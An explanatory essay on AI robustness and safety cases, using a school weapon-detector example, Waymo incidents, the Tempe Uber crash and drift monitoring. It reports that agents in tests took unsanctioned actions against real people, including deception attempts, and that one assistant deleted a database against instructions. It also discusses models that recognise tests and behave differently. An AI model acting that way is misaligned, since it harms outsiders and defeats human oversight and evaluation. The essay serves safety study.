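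The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body separate from AISI Japan, published the second case in August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The staff had not expected agents to use the connection to contact people. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. The most serious attempts failed, one because a human reviewer refused to accept an agent's work, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stresses that the agents did not break out of their test environment.

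Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The prompt was also faulty in a number of runs and implied that no permitted solution existed. For both reasons, the figures should not be read as a 21% misbehaviour rate for Mythos 5. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt explains all of the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

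Neither case fits the "hot mess" description well, because the agents worked at length and coherently on the task they were given. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open connection, but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

There may be a closer parallel with CoinRun. In a properly sealed exercise, "find the secret" and "find the secret without touching anything outside the exercise" lead to the same behaviour, so a model trained only on sealed exercises can't have learned the difference from its training. This is a guess, because neither organisation describes the models' training in enough detail to confirm it.

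A small test also reveals little about behaviour this rare. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, but by the 3 / *n* rule, a developer who sees no incidents in 1,000 independent runs can only claim a rate below one in 333.

### Recognising a test

Anthropic's models mistook the real world for a test. A model can also correctly recognise a test and behave differently because of it. The test result then doesn't show the developer how the model behaves outside tests.

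Suppose the school's agent closes one alert in 100 without a proper check when it takes the alert to be real, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test alerts, a trial of 3,000 should produce about six such errors instead of 30. If it recognises them all, the trial will produce none, and neither would 30,000 more test alerts. The 3 / *n* rule relies on the agent treating test cases like real ones.

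A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use because it concludes that its actions in the test have no consequences. The developer would then overestimate the danger.

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and had 12 models classify them. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. However, the scores depend on the material, because models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, whichever model was judging.

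Recognising a test when asked, thinking about it unprompted and acting on that awareness are different things. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment test results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers artificially changed a model's awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In open-weight reasoning models, adding or deleting written remarks about being tested had small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

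Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is not enough. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without a reasoning mode mentioned being tested in fewer than 1% of runs, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several countermeasures, including making tests more like real use and keeping information about tests out of the training data. The school could mix staged alerts, filmed by its own cameras on ordinary days, into the usual stream and compare how the agent handles staged and real alerts.

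### Limiting the harm an agent can do

A developer who can't rule out wrong goals, random errors or false assumptions can still restrict what the agent can do, most dependably by withholding tools and access that the task doesn't require. An agent without internet access won't act on outside organisations, whatever it has concluded about its surroundings. AISI now intends to justify internet access case by case and to limit which parts of the network an agent can reach.

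An agent's permissions can also depend on circumstances. At Kenwood, the principal passed on an alert that the district's reviewers had already cancelled. If the school's agent can contact the police only through software that rejects cancelled alerts, it can't repeat that mistake.

Narrower permissions make the agent less useful and tests less realistic. AISI had opened the connection because a capable human attacker would have one, and it must now find a way to keep some of that realism. Permissions that are too narrow can also block the right action in an unusual situation, such as reopening an alert that staff cancelled by mistake.

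Stating the scope takes little effort. The instructions should say which systems, people and actions are off limits, and what the agent should do if something it relied on turns out to be false. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope, but it made this judgement after the event and reports no experiment to support it. AISI similarly notes that nobody had told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary.

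Written instructions don't make an action impossible. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. They also cite OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to obtain. The software that carries out the action should therefore require confirmation itself, so that the agent can't skip this step.

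If the school's agent wrongly decides to call the police on about 1% of the 730 false alerts a year, it will make about seven needless calls a year. If a guard has to approve every call and stops 19 of every 20 mistaken ones, the number falls to about one every three years. This assumes that the guard actually checks each request, which becomes less likely as requests pile up, so the school should require confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse.

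Confirmation also takes time. The reviewers at Kenwood needed about two minutes, which could matter a great deal on the one day a year when a real weapon appears. The school might therefore let the agent message staff and lock the outer doors immediately, since a guard can unlock them again, but require a person's approval before it calls the police.

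## Monitoring after release and falling back safely

Permissions and confirmations limit the harm one wrong action can do, but they don't show whether the school's program still works as well as it did in the acceptance test. The lighting, the pupils' clothes and the software all change after release, so the developer has to keep measuring the program's performance and decide in advance what happens if it gets worse.

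### What to watch

| What the developer records | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as brightness and object size | A new camera, darker evenings, a dirty lens | A change in what an input means, such as a sword shape during rehearsals |
| Outputs, such as alerts per day | A sudden rise or fall | Whether the alerts are right |
| Confidence | More objects close to the alert threshold | Errors made with high confidence |
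| True outcomes | The error rate itself | Recent errors, and cases that nobody checks |
| Human overrides, such as cancelled alerts | False alerts, often within minutes | Missed weapons, and false alerts that staff accept |

Overrides are the most convenient of these for the school, because staff cancel false alerts anyway. But staff see only the objects that the program reports, so overrides don't reveal missed weapons. With about one real weapon a year, the school would need decades of true outcomes to tell that detection had fallen.

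The school can instead stage cases, for example by having an actor carry a replica gun past the cameras ten times after dark each month. If the program detects only 68% of weapons at night, it has a 2% chance of finding all ten. If it detects 98%, the chance is 82%. After a single miss, the school would need more trials to tell whether the program has a fault.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. The developer sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's share now, *a*, with its share in the reference data, *r*:

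PSI = sum over all groups of (*a* − *r*) × ln(*a* / *r*)

When night-time cases at the school rise from 10% to 40%, daytime cases fall from 90% to 60%, and the index is

(0.4 − 0.1) × ln(0.4 / 0.1) + (0.6 − 0.9) × ln(0.6 / 0.9) = 0.416 + 0.122 ≈ 0.54.

By a common rule of thumb, index values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large one, but these limits have no fixed relation to harm. This shift lowers average detection from 95% to 86% for the version of the program that is much weaker at night, but has no effect on a version that detects 95% of weapons at any hour. The index is 0.54 in both cases because the formula doesn't include accuracy.

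A very small index value can also accompany a serious problem. Suppose two of the 200,000 objects a day used to look like swords, and the drama club raises that number to 20. If objects are sorted into "sword-shaped" and "other", the index is about 0.0002. If every prop causes an alert, the school gets 20 false alerts a day from props alone, which is ten times its limit for all objects.

Small samples can raise the index even when nothing has changed. With ten equally common groups and 100 alerts in each of the two samples, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. Seasonal differences can also raise it, so it is better to compare December with the previous December than with June.

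### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs within hours. The University of Michigan's hospital used a program from Epic Systems, a medical-records company, to flag patients who might be developing it. It switched the program off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts after the pandemic changed the hospital's patients. Many patients now had a fever because of COVID-19, so fever no longer had the same relation to bacterial sepsis.

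An invented example shows why a drop in the share of correct alerts is hard to detect from inputs and outputs. Suppose a program flags every patient with a fever and fast breathing as a possible sepsis case. In a normal month, 100 of 1,000 patients have these signs, and 40 of those 100 have sepsis. In a month during a pandemic, 300 of 1,000 have the signs, and 45 of those 300 have sepsis. The number of alerts triples, while the share that are correct falls from 40% to 15%.

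The stability index for these signs is 0.27, a large change by the rule of thumb. But an outbreak of real sepsis that tripled the number of patients with fever would produce the same index, and doctors would need the alerts most then. Only diagnoses can distinguish the two situations, and some of the laboratory results needed for them take days. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but it wouldn't make the program better at distinguishing causes of fever.

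Switching the program off was a reasonable fallback because it only gave advice, and nurses and doctors were already watching the patients. Some cases may still have been found later than they would have been with the program. A hospital that had cut its nursing staff because it relied on the alerts would have had much worse options.

### When to raise the alarm

A monitor also makes false alarms, and staff will ignore it if it makes many. Suppose the school's program meets its limit with an average of two false alerts a day, which occur independently. Some days will have five or six by chance. The developer could set the alarm for a single bad day or for the weekly total:

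| Alarm threshold | Needless alarms per year | Chance of an alarm within a week if the average doubles |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 false alerts in a day | 1.7 | 56% |
| At least 24 false alerts in a week | 0.5 | 80% |

The weekly alarm is better on both counts for detecting a lasting change, but the daily one gives an earlier warning of a sudden fault, so the school could use both. The school also needs an alarm for too few false alerts. Three days in a row without a false alert would happen by chance only about once in 400 three-day periods, and a frozen video feed is a more likely explanation.

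Each alarm needs an owner and a response, such as "run ten staged trials today" or "return to the previous version".

### Releasing an update

An update can improve a system's performance in one condition and worsen it in another. The retrained version of the school's program detected more weapons at night but fewer by day. Before releasing an update, the developer should repeat the tests for every slice and rerun the cases that caused earlier failures.

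The developer can then run the new version in shadow mode, in which it judges the same images as the old version but nobody receives its alerts. If the two versions disagree about 60 of the day's 200,000 objects, a person can look at all 60. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make. It also shows little about systems whose actions change what happens next. If new driving software would have moved a car that the old software kept still, the developer can't see what would have happened in the next ten seconds.

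In a staged release, a few units get the update first, and the rest get it only if those units perform well. The developer has to keep the old version ready. A staged release works well for common faults, but a rare one can pass through every stage unnoticed, as Waymo's experience with school buses suggests.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released new driving software on 20 August 2025 and installed it widely in mid-September. Its cars then began driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, explains the cause. An older feature made cars move on when they were in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when a car had correctly stopped for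 a school bus, the software could misclassify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Testing the new prediction method on its own could have missed the fault, because it lay in how the two parts worked together.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rising number of such events and found the cause. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to formally recall the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

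A staged release could have taken months to catch this. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars met school buses thousands of times a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, the cars would have met about 14,000 buses in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or roughly 1,200 per citation. This figure is rough, since some violations bring no citation. If 5% of the cars had received the update first, they would have met about 100 buses a week. By the 3 / *n* rule, a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event would have taken 3,600 encounters, or 36 weeks.

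The same arithmetic applies to checking the fix. In early December, the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports two or three more violations afterwards. The test could reveal an obvious fault, but it was too small to show that a rare one had gone. Cameras on the district's buses provided better evidence, recording 24 violations by mid-January, some of them after the fix.

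One of these had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading pupils and asked a remote worker whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These details come from a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Stopping and asking a person was the right fallback, but it failed because a single wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. Having a second person check the answer would help if the two judged independently, though both could make the same mistake from the same unclear video.

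Five other vehicles passed that bus. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and this may be true. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but comparing this figure with Waymo's 24 requires knowing how often each group meets a bus. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can also affect every car in the fleet until the next update.

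In November 2026, the US regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The continued violations show that the fix didn't solve the whole problem, and the regulator has yet to determine why. The majority of incidents coming after the fix doesn't prove that the rate stayed the same, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months beforehand.

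### What a fallback needs

A fallback is the safer mode a system enters when its own decisions are no longer reliable. Recital 75 of the EU's AI Act, which AESIA quotes, gives an example: developers of high-risk systems may build in ways to "safely interrupt" operation when something is abnormal or the system leaves set boundaries.

Such an interruption needs a trigger, a state that is safe in the particular setting, and people with enough time to take over. Detecting a hazard is not enough if the response is unsafe. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into the flooded section. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers the resulting recall of software in 3,791 cars.

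Waymo had no complete software fix when it filed that report in May. But on the day of the incident, it had used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times where faster roads were more likely to flood. Narrowing the operating conditions was a fallback for the whole fleet, and it gave the engineers time to work on a fix.

The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction in November 2025. It wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had repaired the software, but Waymo disagreed. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the US regulator, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would stop at those times. Passengers would have lost a useful service for more than eight hours of each school day, but children would have faced less risk while Waymo found out whether the fix worked. A narrower ban around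 bus routes might have achieved much of this with less disruption for passengers.

### When every car stops at once

When a single driverless car meets a situation it can't handle, stopping and requesting help is often a sensible fallback. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before they go. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

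In answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems with dark traffic lights in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., its cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and some waited at junctions for an answer. This was around sunset, although Waymo doesn't say whether darkness played a part. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

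A queue like this can grow quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. Suppose remote workers can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive 25. If a blackout raises that to 40, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait ten minutes. The stationary cars also hold up other traffic, which causes more cars to need help.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which probably confuses stops with cars.

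Most cars eventually moved, but the consequences were serious. City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Someone had to collect a car manually at least 63 times. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

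The fallback failed because the cars' problems weren't independent. If each of 829 cars needs help during one minute in a thousand, fewer than one is waiting on average, and a small team can cope. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. It can also disable the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks, which remote help may depend on, and Waymo's own facilities lost power.

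A safer state would have been a legal parking place away from junctions and fire stations. Cars need to head for one before the queue forms, because some can't get there once the streets are blocked. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes address the cause of the December backlog, but they may help less in an earthquake, when roads could be damaged as well as dark. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

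California's regulators have since widened and restricted Waymo's service. The Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved a larger service area in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December blackout. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, replied for the commission that safe driving on public roads was the responsibility of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The approval is therefore not a finding that the cars would cope with another blackout.

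ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked in July for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, after Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock at the Fourth of July celebrations. On 17 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order again narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate, this time because a regulator required it.

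The school could face a smaller version of the same problem if a power cut disabled 50 cameras. If the program sent a notice for each camera and one guard spent five minutes on each, the guard would take more than four hours to reach the last one. A single notice listing the unwatched entrances would be more useful, provided the school has already decided who will stand at each door.

In *AI-IRS*, a presentation from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Nimura (2026) recommends stopping only the affected components and having people take over their work. If the four cameras in the gym fail, the other cameras should keep working. If the agent that screens alerts starts closing them wrongly, the school can send alerts directly to the guards and leave the cameras running. The school can rehearse this fallback by disconnecting ten cameras on an ordinary afternoon and timing how long it takes to get someone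 to every affected door.

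## Using robustness evidence in a safety case

The school now has test results, monitoring records and the timings from a fallback drill. Before it switches the program on, it has to connect this evidence to the harm it wants to prevent. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting.

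The argument starts from a hazard, which is a situation that could lead to harm. A safety requirement limits how often the hazard may occur. The developer then claims that the model behaves as it must for the system to meet that requirement, and supports the claim with evidence such as test results. The developer also has to record any doubt that the evidence leaves. A result such as "45 false alerts in 30 days" can support the claim only after someone has decided how many false alerts would be too many, and why.

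*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top-level claim of a safety case specify the exact version of the system, its task, its operating conditions, the risk its users accept and who has authority over what. The school's claim might be that this version of the program, used with the current cameras and within the written operating conditions, is acceptably safe for alerting guards to visible weapons, provided that a guard reviews every alert before anybody calls the police.

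### A short safety case for the school

Neither version of the program in the retraining comparison detected 95% of weapons both by day and at night. Suppose the school has since bought better night cameras and the developer has trained a version that detects 95% at both times. The school is worried about two hazards.

| Step | First hazard | Second hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Somebody carries a visible weapon past a camera and no alert follows | Armed police confront an unarmed pupil after a false alert |
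| Safety requirement | The system reports at least 95% of visible weapons, by day and at night | At most one such visit in ten years |
| Claim about the model | It detects at least 95% in each slice | It raises at most two false alerts a day |
| Evidence | 200 staged trials by day with one miss, and 200 at night with three | 30 days in shadow mode with 45 false alerts |
| Remaining doubt | An attacker may not hold a gun as the actors did | The month may have been unusually quiet, and guards may confirm a false alert |

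The evidence about the model is only just adequate. Three misses in 200 night-time trials give a 95% upper bound of 7.75 / 200, or 3.9%, on the miss rate. One miss by day gives an upper bound of 2.4%. The 45 false alerts average 1.5 a day, with an upper bound of about 1.9 a day if they occurred independently. Counting alerts by the day means the developer doesn't have to decide how many separate trials there are in 200 judgements of the same bag. The alerts may still not be independent, because one clarinet player could account for a dozen of them.

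The weakest part of the safety case is the guards' review of alerts. Two false alerts a day make 7,300 in ten years, so to meet the second requirement the guards can wrongly confirm only one in 7,300. Suppose the developer shows them 300 false alerts and they dismiss every one. By the 3 / *n* rule, this supports a rate below one in 100, which is 73 times too high and would still allow about seven police visits a year. Showing the required rate by testing would take about 22,000 reviews without a mistake, and guards in a trial probably check more carefully than guards who have done the job for years.

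At Kenwood, the reviewers dismissed the alert, but the police came anyway. The safety case therefore also needs a claim that the messaging software prevents anyone from forwarding a cancelled alert, and a test of that claim.

Improving the classifier further would do little to strengthen this part of the argument. Halving the false alerts would reduce needless visits from about seven a year to between three and four. The school would gain more by changing what follows an alert, for example by having a member of staff check in person before anybody calls the police. This check would delay the call in a real attack, so the school would need to reassess the first hazard whenever it changes how it handles the second.

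### When the backup fails for the same reason

Engineers often strengthen a weak link by adding a second one. How much this helps depends on a probability that separate tests of the two can't reveal:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose a model misses 5% of weapons and a second sensor misses 10%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. But if darkness causes most of the failures in both, the second sensor might miss 60% of the weapons the model misses. Together they would then miss 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%, six times as many.

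We can see how this can happen using the school's numbers. Suppose the first sensor is the version of the program that was weak at night, and the second is a camera that works extremely well by day but barely works after dark.

| | Share of cases | First misses | Second misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 2% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Night | 10% | 32% | 93.3% | 29.9% |
| Overall | | 5% | 10% | 3% |

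Within each row, the two cameras fail independently. Their failures are dependent overall only because both cameras do badly at night. After dark, the second camera raises detection from 68% to about 70%, so the school would have paid for a backup that hardly helps when the school needs one. A metal detector at the door might be a better purchase even if its average detection rate is lower than the camera's, because it doesn't need light.

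A developer can discover this only by testing both sensors on the same cases. By the 3 / *n* rule, to support the claim that both sensors miss the same weapon less than 0.5% of the time, the developer needs about 600 joint trials, with at least one sensor detecting the weapon in every trial. A claim about performance at night requires 600 such trials at night.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If two guards each wrongly confirm one false alert in 100, and their mistakes are independent, the police make a needless visit about once in 14 years, which is rare enough for the school. But both guards look at the same grainy picture. If the second repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, the police make more than four needless visits a year.

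*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work on why different kinds of evidence may not support a claim independently. For example, the school's staged trials and its tests on artificially darkened images are not independent if both use the same three replica guns, because a program that has learned to recognise those replicas will pass both.

### Miles without a death

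A developer might try to avoid all these links by pointing to the outcome, that the system has been in use and nobody has died. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving this would take. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet of self-driving cars is no worse, it must drive

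2.996 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only about a 22% chance of completing the first 275 million without one.

Fleets are now large enough to cover these distances. If each of the 3,791 cars in Waymo's flood recall drove 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But a single software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so a developer who adds up miles across versions has to argue that miles driven with the old software are still evidence about the new software. Miles on dry city streets are also weak evidence about performance on icy motorways, while the human average includes both kinds of driving.

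So developers rely on evidence that accumulates faster, such as minor collisions, simulations and tests of single components. For each kind of evidence, they also need an argument that links it to deaths.

### Where the standards put robustness

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for cars, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as intended and still fail to show a pedestrian in dark clothes. In the standard's terms, this failing is a functional insufficiency, and the darkness that exposes it is a triggering condition. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. The developer has to shrink the two hazardous groups, and robustness tests help by turning unknown triggering conditions into known ones. In the school example, testing made dusk a known triggering condition, but the clarinet stays unknown until somebody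 plays one.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies the same approach to the AI component of a car. The developer derives the component's requirements, which can include robustness, from the vehicle's safety requirements. Even a good robustness figure doesn't count as evidence under this scheme unless it traces back to a hazard.

The York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), also covers robustness explicitly. It has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In the second, the developer writes requirements for performance and robustness. For the school, the performance requirement is to detect 95% of weapons, and the robustness requirement is to do so at every light level from 10 lux up. The data must then include those light levels, and the verification must test them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety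 Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety case that applies such patterns to an object detector and includes robustness among the network properties to verify.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not set a minimum detection rate. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600 counts an argument as valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence is itself valid. A robustness test on unrepresentative images would fail the second condition.

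The same paper is about updating confidence in an argument while the system is in use. Subjective logic, the tool it uses, keeps disbelief and ignorance apart. In the usual form, after *r* successes and *s* failures,

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Before any trials, uncertainty is 100%. After eight successes and two failures, belief is 67%, disbelief 17% and uncertainty 17%. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the success rate is the same but uncertainty has dropped to 2%. A guard's monthly trials could update the school's case in this way, as long as the trials still resemble real use.

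These documents leave the choice of tests and limits largely to the developer. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) objects that general robustness standards don't yet contain enough detail to guide these choices, and proposes supplementing them with field-specific standards and shared benchmarks. The objection seems fair, because a developer could follow every stage of AMLAS and still choose a range of light levels that leaves out the school's car park in December.

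### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash is detailed enough to separate the model's errors from the designers' errors.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Over the next few seconds, the model failed to classify her consistently, switching several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other", although she was walking steadily across the road the whole time.

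Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing track of the pedestrian's movement into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second because the engineers had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. When the delay ended, a collision was unavoidable. In that situation, the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown instead of full braking, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

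A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, and was about 22 metres away. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have left a speed of

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

This ignores the time brakes take to respond, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive a collision at such speeds than at 39 mph.

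Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

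A better classifier would probably have saved Herzberg, since a stable label would have preserved her track. But the car could also have stopped with the same wrong labels if it had kept her positions and slowed for a moving object it couldn't identify. The two kinds of fault are also connected. Weak robustness in ordinary driving caused too many false alarms, so the engineers added the one-second delay, which left no time in this case.

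### How much of safety is robustness?

Many AI safety researchers treat robustness as central. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), included distribution shift among its five research problems. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot learns habits in an office that could be dangerous on a factory floor. The paper's more worrying case is a system that doesn't detect that its surroundings have changed. For example, a program might give a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody passes the case to a doctor, so the same fault causes the error and keeps a doctor from checking it.

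*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) named robustness as one of four main problem areas and gave another reason why it matters. Developers increasingly train one model using a second model's ratings of its behaviour. This training in effect searches for inputs that the second model rates wrongly, and it will find them. A second model with rare absurd errors may therefore be good enough for ordinary use but unsafe as a training target.

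Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties, and that a system can have either without the other. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs sent a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors and the software each met their specifications, but nobody had correctly specified how they should work together. Similarly, Waymo's cars drove past school buses because of how a new prediction method interacted with an older rule.

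Conversely, an unreliable system may still be safe, for example if the school's program breaks down every week but always signals the failure, and guards then stand at the doors.

One reply to Leveson's objection is that "robustness" can cover the whole system, including guards and messages. Kenwood and Tempe then both count as failures of robustness, and the objection no longer applies. This definition is reasonable, but under it a test of the classifier no longer measures robustness. Developers who use the broad meaning when they promise safety and the narrow one when they report results are claiming more than they have tested.

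Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of ability into one capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with it across many models. Many correlated closely, including some robustness tests, though resistance to jailbreaks generally did not. A company could therefore use some safety benchmarks to present the normal gains of a larger model as progress in safety. Hendrycks, the paper's senior author, considers robustness important.

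The fog example from ImageNet-C shows the mechanism, since the newer network's whole advantage over AlexNet in fog came from better accuracy in general.

This objection hardly matters for a safety case. A guard in the fog needs the program to find the gun, whether robustness research or a bigger model made that possible. It matters more to whoever decides what research to fund, since there is little point in paying for an improvement that will arrive anyway. But some of the improvement apparently won't arrive on its own. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy rose much faster than their reliability, and irrelevant text still changed individual answers from models whose average scores barely moved.

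I would weight robustness evidence according to where the hazard comes from. When a single model's output leads directly to harm, as with a wrong diagnosis that nobody checks, safety depends mostly on robustness.

 When guards, messages and other software stand in between, as at the school, it is one link among several and often not the weakest.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must also withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies as far as possible, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. It doesn't set a numerical threshold for an appropriate level, so a provider has to justify its own, and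 a safety case is a natural place to do so.

Recital 75 explains the purpose of the duty, but a recital only guides interpretation and creates no obligation by itself. Spain's AESIA reads it strictly in its guide, which isn't legally binding, and writes that a system must be prepared to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when nobody can guarantee its robustness. The recital gives safe interruption only as an example.

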